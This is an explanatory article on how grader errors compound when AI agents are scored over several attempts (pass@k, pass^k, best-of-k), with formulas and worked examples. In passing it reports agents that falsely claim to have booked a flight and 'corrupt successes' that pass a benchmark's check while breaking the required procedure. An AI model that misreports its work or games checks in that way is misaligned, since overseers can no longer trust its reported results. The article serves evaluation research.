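# How judge false positives compound in pass@k and best-of-k scoring of AI agents

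## How agents are graded over several attempts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database. Developers and outside testers measure agents' abilities by counting how many tasks they complete in a set, called a benchmark. They usually run the agent several times on each task, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and runs with the same instructions can end differently. A test program, another language model or a person then judges whether each run succeeded. Some of these judgments are wrong. If a score credits the agent when any run passes, each extra run is another chance for a failure to be marked as a success, so the score can rise even though the agent's ability hasn't changed.

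An attempt is one complete run at a task, however long it takes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs, and each attempt covered the whole exchange between the model and its tools. The grader is whatever judges an attempt. Research on sampling usually calls it a "verifier".

Recent models' results still vary considerably between attempts at the same task. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in real software products, scored each model over three attempts per task. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded on 73.79% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 87.62% of tasks and all three times on 58.82%, so on nearly 29% of tasks, a single attempt could have shown either success or failure.

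### What graders check

The simplest graders look for an exact match. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the organisers hide a string of characters (the flag) inside a system, and the grader compares the agent's submission with it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as oracle verifiers, meaning that they never accept wrong work, and note that most fields have no such verifier. The term "oracle grader" often refers more strictly to a grader that also never rejects correct work, which is mostly an idealisation.

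Unit tests are a weaker check because they run the agent's code only on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Stroebl and colleagues found a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but instead turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Many agent tasks change a database or file, so the grader can compare its final state with the one the task called for. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents this way and also checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. The paper concedes that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent might return a purchase without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the expected state.

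Where no such check exists, testers use a judge, a language model that reads the record of the attempt. The judge in *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of desktop-computer tasks, applies written criteria, 6.5 per task on average. It runs once per criterion, each time with the agent's full action history and every screenshot. Some benchmarks use both approaches. According to *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, requires certain facts to appear word for word in one of the agent's messages and uses a judge to decide whether the agent behaved as it should.

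The evidence a grader checks matters as much as the type of grader. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that, in business software, checking only the agent's final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems, compared with also checking the agent's steps and the final state.

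Testers usually measure other graders against human judgments, but people err too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two annotators who labeled the same 103 web tasks agreed 79.6% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

### Five ways to score ten attempts

Suppose a shop's agent makes ten attempts to process the same customer return. A judge scores each attempt out of ten and accepts any that scores seven or higher. The last column shows whether each attempt actually succeeded, which a tester normally does not know.

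| Attempt | Judge's mark | Accepted? | Really succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 4 | no | no |
| 3 | 8 | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 6 | no | yes |
| 6 | 9 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 1 | no | no |
| 8 | 5 | no | no |
| 9 | 7 | yes | no |
| 10 | 2 | no | no |

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the judge accepts three of ten attempts, the estimate is 30%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it suits work where one good result is enough, such as a search for a bug fix. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits an agent that has to be consistent, such as one that serves customers all day.

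Best-of-k and resampling both select one answer from several attempts. In best-of-k, the agent makes k attempts, and the user receives, or the tester scores, the one the grader rates highest. Among the first five attempts above, that is attempt 3, a failure. Among all ten, it is attempt 6, a success. In resampling, the agent keeps trying until the grader accepts an attempt, so here it would stop at attempt 3 and return the same failure.

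Pass@k grew out of program synthesis. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated step-by-step descriptions into C++ programs and reported a "success rate at B", the share of cases solved within a budget of B trials. In each trial, the system could compile a program and run it on a public set of tests. It then had to submit one program that also passed a hidden set of tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited the metric to that paper and made it standard under the name pass@k. In their version, a problem counts as solved if any of the k programs passes the unit tests, with no second set of tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure whether a service agent succeeds at the same task every time.

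### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each task and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number n of attempts (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and calculate for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. For the ten attempts above, n = 10 and c = 3. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no accepted attempt. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

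The formula is unbiased, meaning that its results average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, all the attempts in any given group of k fail with probability (1−p)^k. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of groups of k in which every attempt failed, so its average is also (1−p)^k.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed pass rate, gives a value that is too low on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. With a pass rate of 0.3 and five attempts, this formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%. It treats the k attempts as drawn from the pool with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k). For two attempts that is 3/45, or 6.7%. For five it is zero, since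 the judge accepted only three.

Both formulas use c, the number of attempts the grader accepted. Only two attempts in the table actually succeeded, and setting c = 2 lowers the pass@5 estimate from 91.7% (judged pass@5) to 77.8% (true pass@5).

### Four outcomes and two easily confused rates

A grader is right when it accepts a success (a true positive) or rejects a failure (a true negative), and wrong when it accepts a failure (a false positive) or rejects a success (a false negative). Attempts 3 and 9 above are false positives and attempt 5 is a false negative. Anthropic describes a real false negative from τ²-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 left the customer better off by finding a loophole in an airline's policy, but failed the task as written.

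Rates need more than ten attempts, so take a thousand, spread over many tasks.

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, t, is the share of real successes that the grader accepts (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate, f, is the share of real failures that it accepts (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded (90 out of 135, or 66.7%). The false discovery rate is the share of accepted attempts that really failed (45 out of 135, or 33.3%).

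So a grader that is wrong about one failure in twenty produces a pile of passes of which one in three is bogus. The same 45 attempts sit on top of both fractions. Underneath, the false-positive rate has all the failures and the false discovery rate has all the acceptances, and the second number depends on how often the agent succeeds. If p is the share of attempts that really succeed, then

false discovery rate = f(1−p) / (f(1−p) + tp)

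If the same grader judges a stronger agent, one that succeeds 500 times in a thousand, it accepts 450 successes and 25 failures, and the false discovery rate is 5.3%. With a weak agent that succeeds 20 times in a thousand, the grader accepts 18 successes and 49 failures, and the rate is 73.1%. If the agent never succeeds, every pass is false, although the false positive rate f is still 5%.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish the false positive rate from the false discovery rate. Stroebl and colleagues refer to a model's "false positive rate", but their argument depends on the probability that a program is correct given that it passed the tests. That is precision, so their rate is closer to a false discovery rate. Rosset and colleagues use the term both ways in one paper. Their main results give the share of human-labelled failures that a judge accepted, which is f. They also re-examined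 30 attempts that another benchmark's annotators had labelled as successes, rejected 8, and reported an "FPR" of about 0.27. Because the annotators had accepted all 30, this figure is a false discovery rate, and we can infer little from it about how often they would pass a failed attempt.

Their main results also show how much a judge's false-positive rate and false discovery rate can differ. One older judge, built on GPT-4o for the WebVoyager benchmark, had a false-positive rate of 45% on one set of attempts and 60% on another. The published accuracy figures imply a false discovery rate of about 31% on the first set and 77% on the second. The agent had succeeded in more than half of the attempts in the first set but only about a sixth of those in the second.

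The error rate an auditor can measure depends on which attempts they sample. Re-checking accepted attempts gives the false discovery rate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) instead sampled 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and states that such a sample can show false negatives but no false positives. Calculating the false positive rate f requires the total number of actual failures, so an auditor needs to sample both accepted and rejected attempts, or use a set of attempts that somebody labelled before the grader saw them.

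### Can it ever do the task, and is its answer right?

A score over several attempts can measure either whether the agent can do the task at all in k tries or whether the answer it finally submits is correct. Brown and colleagues call the first "coverage" and the second "precision", a looser use of that word than the statistical one above. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two scores the generation-verification gap. It arises when the model produces a correct answer but the selection method fails to pick it.

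The gap between pass@k and best-of-k scores can be wide. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. At least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one program per problem without using the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, 44.5% passed. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama model on competition-style mathematics. At least one answer was correct for 98.44% of the problems, but their best selection method picked a correct answer for only 41.41%. More attempts do little to close such a gap while the grader makes mistakes.

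Pass@k is a weaker test than it sounds. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out that it approaches 100% as k grows for any task on which the chance of success is above zero. They compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%, while the second scores 50% on both. Luck alone can also produce a high pass@k. On one set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts, which Dragoi and colleagues attribute to the small number of possible answers.

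Pass@k also rests on an unstated assumption that the grader is always right. Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k equals the result of best-of-k when an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance picks the solution, but correctness is still defined by those tests. Anthropic's guide defines pass@k as the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts, which is how most readers understand it. Testers compute the chance of at least one accepted solution. The two are equal if the grader makes no mistakes. Otherwise, judged pass@k mixes the agent's successes with the grader's mistakes, and on a task that the agent can never do, every accepted solution is a grader's mistake.

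## How a small error rate grows with the number of attempts

If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, an agent that can never do a task still has a 1% chance of a recorded success after one attempt. The chance of at least one recorded success rises to 9.6% after ten attempts and 63.4% after a hundred.

These figures assume that grading errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one attempt doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. They also assume that the agent succeeds with the same probability p on every attempt at a given task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, states these assumptions formally and lets p and the error rates differ between tasks. Real graders often violate independence, since an agent that fails the same way twice tends to get the same verdict twice, but assuming it makes exact answers possible.

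The grader can accept an attempt in two ways. Either the attempt succeeds (probability p) and the grader recognises it (probability t), or it fails (probability 1−p) and the grader accepts it anyway (probability f). The chance that the grader accepts a single attempt is therefore

s = tp + f(1−p)

The grader rejects all k attempts with probability (1−s)^k, so

judged pass@k = 1 − (1−s)^k

### The false-pass floor

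If the agent can never do the task, p is zero and s equals f. Judged pass@k is then 1 − (1−f)^k, the false-pass floor.

| False-positive rate f | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

The floor never exceeds k times f, and it is close to k times f when that product is small. So false positives barely matter when k is far below 1/f. To keep the floor under 5%, a grader can wrongly accept at most about one in 195 failed attempts when k is 10, and about one in 1,950 when k is 100.

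Statisticians call the same quantity the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false claim in a set of trials. The gravitational-wave detection paper *False discovery rate* discusses it for searches that try many sky directions in parallel.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute checked whether false positives could explain their own results. Their models' average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten. The judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they had two stronger models re-score a sample of its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, or 0.05%. At that rate, false positives add at most 0.5 percentage points over ten attempts, far too little to explain the 19-point rise.

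However, a single observed error gives only a rough estimate of f. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 0.26%, and at the upper end the floor is 2.6% for ten attempts and 23% for a hundred. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, had the same problem with image generators, which they sampled 256 times per prompt. They scored images against the wrong prompts to measure how often the automatic evaluators passed them. One evaluator passed 1 of 3,200, which puts the floor at 7.7% for 256 attempts, with an upper bound of 31.6%. Another passed none of 2,108, but the upper bound on its floor was still 30.5%, so finding no errors in about 2,000 failures doesn't rule out a high floor over hundreds of attempts.

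### Inflation rises, then falls

Now suppose that the agent sometimes does the task and that the grader recognises every real success (t = 1). The chance that the grader rejects an attempt, 1−s, is then (1−p)(1−f), because the attempt must fail and the grader must notice. Subtracting true pass@k from judged pass@k gives

inflation = [1 − (1−p)^k (1−f)^k] − [1 − (1−p)^k] = (1−p)^k × [1 − (1−f)^k]

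The first factor is the chance that all k attempts really failed, and the second is the floor. A false pass changes the result only when none of the k attempts really succeeded. More attempts make a false pass more likely, but they also make a real success more likely, in which case a false pass makes no difference. Since the first factor is at most 1, the floor is the most that false positives can add on any task.

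With p = 1% and f = 5%:

| Attempts | True pass@k | Judged pass@k | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45.9% | 36.3 |
| 35 | 29.7% | 88.3% | 58.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.8% | 36.4 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 100.0% | 4.9 |

The peak comes where the derivative with respect to k is zero, at

k = ln(1 + ln(1−f)/ln(1−p)) / (−ln(1−f))

which is 35.3 here. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time instead, inflation peaks at four attempts and reaches only 7.6 points.

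Peak inflation depends almost entirely on the ratio of f to p. When the two are equal, inflation peaks at 25 points, with true pass@k at 50% and judged pass@k at 75%. Even after f is cut from 5% to 0.5%, inflation on a task that the agent completes in 0.1% of attempts still peaks at 58 points, after about 358 attempts. Testers tend to allow many attempts on tasks that agents rarely complete, so a grader that is accurate enough for ordinary tasks may not be accurate enough for these.

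When testers don't know p, a late pass deserves more suspicion than an early one, because a long run of rejections suggests that p is low. If p is known, an accepted fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be false than an accepted first. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of passes that are false when t = 1 and one attempt in N has passed. They take 1/N as the pass rate and subtract the part that false positives would produce. With f = 5%, the estimated false share is about 5% when one attempt in two passes, 37% when one in eight does, and 100% when one in twenty does.

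Rao and colleagues had human experts re-check mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. Among problems that needed two attempts to produce an accepted solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. This rise fits the calculation, although the 28% starting level suggests that the verifier's false positive rate, f, was much higher than 5%.

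### The gap between two models shrinks

False positives also hide differences between models. Suppose that models A and B succeed on a task with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the same grader judges both. With t = 1,

judged gap = (1−p_B)^k (1−f)^k − (1−p_A)^k (1−f)^k = (1−f)^k × true gap

At f = 5%, the judged gap is 60% of the true gap after ten attempts and 0.6% after a hundred. For example, if A succeeds on 5% of attempts and B on 2%, their true pass@10 scores are 40.1% and 18.3%, but their judged scores are 64.2% and 51.1%. The gap shrinks from almost 22 points to 13. At a hundred attempts, the true gap is still 12.7 points, but the judged gap is less than a tenth of a point, which is too small for any benchmark of ordinary size to detect.

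The better model, A, stays ahead of B as long as f is the same for both. If B's failures look more convincing than A's, the order can reverse. Suppose A succeeds on 2% of attempts and the grader accepts 1% of its failures, while B succeeds on 1% and the grader accepts 5% of its failures. The grader then accepts 3.0% of A's attempts and 6.0% of B's, so B leads at every k.

A very large k also makes models harder to tell apart, which is partly why *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 attempts.

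### Missed successes pull the other way

A grader with t below 1 misses some real successes, which lowers the score. On a single task it is easy to tell which error wins. Judged pass@k is 1 − (1−s)^k and true pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, so the judged score is too low whenever s is less than p, that is, when

(1−t)p > f(1−p)

This condition does not depend on the number of attempts. If missed successes outweigh false positives on one attempt, they also do so on a hundred. The two errors balance when the agent's true success rate is p = f/(f + 1 − t), and the grader understates the agent's performance on any task where p is higher than that.

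The judge that McFadyen and colleagues used missed 22 of 184 correct answers, or 12.0%. With f at 0.05%, its balance point is about 0.4%, so it understates a model on any question that the model answers correctly more often than that. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, had a false-positive rate of 2.0% and rejected 39.2% of correct responses, which puts its balance point at 4.9%. The review also cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a mathematics benchmark. If those figures are shares of the wrong and right answers respectively, this verifier overstates a model on every problem that the model solves less than about two-thirds of the time.

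The balance between a judge's false positives and missed successes can change from one benchmark to the next. In *LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, three annotators checked every verdict a language-model judge gave on two benchmarks. On one, 293 of the judge's 294 errors were missed successes. On the other, it missed 18 successes and gave 16 false positives.

Extra attempts make up for missed successes but not for false positives. If an agent completes a task on 20% of attempts and the grader recognises 80% of those successes, the grader accepts a real success on 16% of attempts, and the probability of at least one accepted success in thirty attempts is 99.5%. If the agent cannot do the task, further attempts cannot correct a false pass. On a benchmark with both kinds of task, the balance between the two kinds of error therefore depends on k.

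### Averaging over a benchmark

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing each task in half of a benchmark on any given attempt, and can never complete the tasks in the other half. The grader has t = 80% and f = 1%.

| Attempts | True pass@k | Judged pass@k | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.9% | −1.1 |
| 10 | 44.6% | 46.8% | +2.2 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 81.7% | +31.7 |

The grader slightly understates the agent's success rate at k = 1 but greatly overstates it at k = 100, so checking it only at k = 1 could wrongly suggest that the benchmark's scores are conservative. As k grows, true pass@k levels off at 50%, the share of tasks that the agent can do at all, while judged pass@k keeps climbing towards 100%.

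The formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged, because putting the average success rate into it gives the wrong answer. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

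False positives also inflate the score most on those 44 problems. If the model could never solve them, a grader with f = 1% would add about 3 points to the benchmark score at ten attempts and 22 at a hundred from these problems alone. When the agent can solve the remaining tasks within k attempts, inflation is roughly the share of unsolvable tasks multiplied by the floor.

A tester can observe only the share of tasks with no accepted attempt, which is smaller than the share that is truly unsolved. Wang and colleagues calculate that false positives can have added at most U × F/(1−F) to the score, where U is the share with no accepted attempt and F is the floor. They compared a slow image generator with a faster version trained to imitate it. After 256 attempts, the slow model had no accepted image for 1.1% of prompts and the fast one for 16.8%. At the measured error rate, false positives could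 have added at most 0.1 points to the slow model's score and 1.4 to the fast one's. The measured gap was 15.6 points in the slow model's favour, so false positives could not have created it. They would have narrowed it, because the fast model had more unsolved prompts that the evaluator could wrongly accept.

Dragoi and colleagues also show why pass@k is fragile at large k. They prove that it is a weighted average, over all rates τ between 0 and 1, of the share of tasks that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of attempts. The weights are k(1−τ)^(k−1), so a larger k shifts weight towards rates near zero. The total weight on rates below f is 1 − (1−f)^k, which equals the false-pass floor. At k = 100, 63.4% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%, where a grader with f = 1% accepts roughly as many failures as successes, or more.

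### One false pass among n attempts

Suppose that the grader accepted exactly one of the n attempts in a pool, wrongly. With c = 1, the usual estimator of pass@k gives

1 − C(n−1, k)/C(n, k) = 1 − (n−k)/n = k/n

because a random group of k attempts includes the accepted one with probability k/n. With 200 attempts and k = 100, one mistake gives an unsolvable task a score of 50%, and a second mistake takes it to 75%. When k equals n, a single mistake marks the task as fully solved.

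A false positive raises pass@k less when other attempts at the same task also pass. In the earlier example of ten attempts at a customer return, one pass gives a pass@5 of 50%, a second adds 27.8 percentage points, and a third adds 13.9. For this reason, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with a version of pass@k that requires two accepted attempts.

A larger pool of n attempts doesn't reduce the inflation. With f = 1%, the grader wrongly accepts at least one of 200 failed attempts on 87% of unsolvable tasks. Each mistake adds less to the score in a larger pool, but there are proportionately more mistakes, so the average stays at the floor. The estimator is unbiased for judged pass@k, so a larger n only estimates that inflated value more precisely.

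### When every attempt must pass

Under pass^k, the judged score on one task is s^k, so an unsolvable task scores f^k, which shrinks as k grows. With f = 5% and four attempts, that is about six in a million, compared with a pass@4 floor of 18.5%. Missed successes are the bigger problem for pass^k. If an agent succeeds on every attempt but the grader recognises only 90% of those successes, judged pass^10 is 34.9%.

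False positives can still inflate pass^k considerably on tasks an agent often completes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts and the grader accepts two-thirds of its failures, so that 90% of attempts pass. True pass^4 is 24% and judged pass^4 is 66%. Pass@4 hardly changes, because both the true and judged values are above 99%.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found something similar in real agents. It recalculated the scores of six systems after removing "corrupt successes", in which the agent passed the benchmark's check but broke the required procedure. All six lost more than half of their pass^4 score, but the effect on pass@4 varied. One system's pass@4 fell only from 92% to 87%, while its pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%. Another system's pass@4 fell from 84% to 36%. Pass^k guards against a grader's occasional mistakes on tasks that an agent can't do, but offers little protection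 if the grader overlooks a common kind of failure.

### The best of several noisy scores

Some judges score attempts instead of accepting or rejecting them, and the tester reports the highest score among k attempts. Wang and colleagues estimate the expected highest score from n attempts by averaging the maximum over every possible group of k. For the ten customer-return attempts, the average score was 4.7 out of 10, and the expected highest score among five was 8.2. Part of that increase is real, because some attempts are better than others, and the rest comes from picking attempts that the judge happened to overrate.

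Suppose that all the attempts are equally good and each mark is the true quality plus random noise that averages zero. A single mark is then right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average. For normally distributed noise, the expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations with two attempts, 1.54 with ten, 2.25 with fifty and 2.51 with a hundred. Unlike the false-pass floor, this excess has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln k. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) prove in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* that for ten independent marks with equally variable noise, the excess cannot pass 2.12 standard deviations, whatever the distribution of the noise.

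If the attempts differ in quality, the judge's noise causes only part of the rise in the highest mark. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest of ten marks is on average 2.18 of those standard deviations above the mean. The true quality of that attempt is on average only half as far above the mean.

The same bias appears whenever someone picks the top scorer and reports its score. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight set-ups of one language model, giving each its own eight questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The winner's score exceeded the best set-up's true accuracy by 18.9 points on average. The noise came from the choice of questions, not from a faulty grader. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), one system picked the best of 3 to 50 candidate versions while a rival picked from 3, and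 the first system's bias grew with the number of candidates. The paper concludes that such a comparison partly measures "who searched harder".

McFadyen and colleagues may have underestimated this effect on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a judge marks from 0 to 1. Their models' average score rose from 50.1% with one attempt to 78.4% with ten. Measured against two stronger models, the judge's errors averaged −0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.239. They argue that such symmetric noise cancels out over many submissions, which is true of an average, but crediting the best of ten attempts tends to select answers the judge overmarked. The judge's mark was more than 0.20 too high on 17% of submissions, and an answer counted as a success at around 0.38. If overmarking is equally common at every level of quality and independent between attempts, a model whose answers are all worth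 0.20 would reach that threshold within ten attempts at least 84% of the time. The judge's errors clustered on particular questions, which makes the real effect smaller, but noise could still account for some of the 28-point rise.

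## Why best-of-k accuracy stops rising when the grader errs

Most people who use an agent need a single answer, such as one patch to merge into a program. If the agent can do a task at all, true and judged pass@k both approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. But the chance that the returned answer is right levels off at a lower value that depends on the grader.

### A formula for the returned answer

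Suppose the agent makes k attempts, throws away those the grader rejects, and returns one of the rest at random. If the grader rejects every attempt, the agent returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the chance that the returned answer is right, assuming as before that attempts at a given task are independent and equally likely to succeed.

As before, the grader accepts any one attempt with probability s = tp + f(1−p). The part that comes from real successes is a = tp, so an accepted attempt is right with probability a/s, the grader's precision on that task. Further attempts don't change this fraction. They only make it more likely that there is something to return. So

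S_k = (a/s) × [1 − (1−s)^k]

The part in square brackets is judged pass@k. As k grows it approaches 1, and S_k approaches a/s, the ceiling.

Iyengar's proof puts the attempts in a random order. Picking at random from the accepted attempts is the same as taking the first accepted one in that order, so the formula also covers resampling with a limit of k attempts.

Take an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts, and a grader that recognises 90% of successes and accepts 5% of failures:

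| Attempts | True pass@k | Judged pass@k | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 76.5% | 51.0% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 94.5% | 63.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% |

After fifty attempts the agent has almost certainly produced a right answer, and a third of the time it returns a wrong one.

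The ceiling is easiest to work out as odds. Before grading, the odds that an attempt succeeded are p to 1−p, here 1 to 9. Acceptance multiplies them by t/f, here 18, which gives 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A strict grader can therefore have a higher ceiling than a lenient one even if it rejects most successful attempts. With the same agent, a grader that accepts 30% of successes and 0.1% of failures has a ceiling of 97%, while one that accepts 95% of successes and 1% of failures has a ceiling of 91%. However, the strict grader takes more attempts to approach its ceiling. After ten attempts it returns a right answer 26% of the time, against 61% for the lenient one, and it only overtakes the lenient one at around a hundred attempts.

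Iyengar found this trade-off in real software agents fixing bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public code. A language model scored each patch. When the agent had one attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. The best policy used no grader for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

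Under this formula, every accepted attempt on a given task has the same chance of being right, so the agent gains nothing by continuing after the first acceptance. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget, and the success rate was within a quarter of a point of the full budget's. The ceiling hardly matters for small budgets, because false positives lower S_k by at most k times f, the same limit that applies to the false-pass floor.

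### Returning the top-scored attempt

Many systems return the highest-scoring attempt rather than a random accepted one. With more attempts, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and Iyengar proves that accuracy approaches the fraction of attempts with top scores that are correct. If a judge gives whole-number marks, this limit is the precision of the highest mark it ever awards.

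This can be better or worse than the average precision a/s. Suppose the judge in the example above marks out of ten, accepts anything from seven up, and awards its marks like this:

| Mark | Share of successes | Share of failures | Chance that an attempt with this mark is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 35.7% |
| 7 to 9 | 80% | 3% | 74.8% |
| Below 7 | 10% | 95% | 1.2% |

The judge still accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, but polished failures receive a disproportionate share of its tens. If the agent returns an attempt from the highest score band, chosen at random if there are several, its answer is right 48% of the time with ten attempts, 54% with twenty and 38% with a hundred. Accuracy falls between twenty and a hundred attempts because it becomes more likely that some failure earns a ten. If the judge had given a ten to 30% of successes and 0.1% of failures, accuracy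 would have approached 97% as attempts increased.

Iyengar saw both cases with one scoring system, Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak graders. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the answer with the top Weaver score was right 86% of the time with 4 attempts and 93% with 64. Choosing among answers that a language-model judge had accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the top Weaver score gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge verdict per answer.

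Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that resampling beats best-of-k with the same compute, and that the two reach the same accuracy with unlimited compute. This fits Iyengar's result if a resampler with a bigger budget sets a stricter pass mark, since the strictest mark admits only attempts at the top of the range. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results at low budgets generally can't predict results at high ones. In the example above, accuracy up to twenty attempts depends mostly on how the judge handles middling marks, so those results can't show what happens among attempts marked ten.

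### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

In 2024, Brown and colleagues used repeated sampling to raise an open model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Five attempts with the open model also fixed more bugs than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. But the unit tests that would have picked the winning patch also decided whether it was right, so a wrong patch that passed them counted as a success.

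Stroebl and colleagues used separate tests for grading programs and for checking whether they were actually correct. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, they used the original unit tests as the grader. For ground truth, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the same exercises. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval (1,000 for one model, Command Light) and 50 on MBPP. After they dropped exercises with faulty or inconsistent tests, 150 HumanEval exercises and 321 MBPP exercises remained.

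The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Exercises with poor tests caused most of this difference between weak and strong models. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these exercises.

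If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the grader's precision on a weak model's answers, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts. The agent in the first table has a ceiling of 66.7%. It needs ten attempts to match a model that is right half the time and 26 to match one that is right 65% of the time, but it can never match one that is right 70% of the time. Many of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

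The comparison understates the strong model's advantage because that model gets only one attempt and no grader. Still, a weak model can catch up if its accuracy ceiling is above the strong model's single-attempt accuracy. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile then depends on their price.

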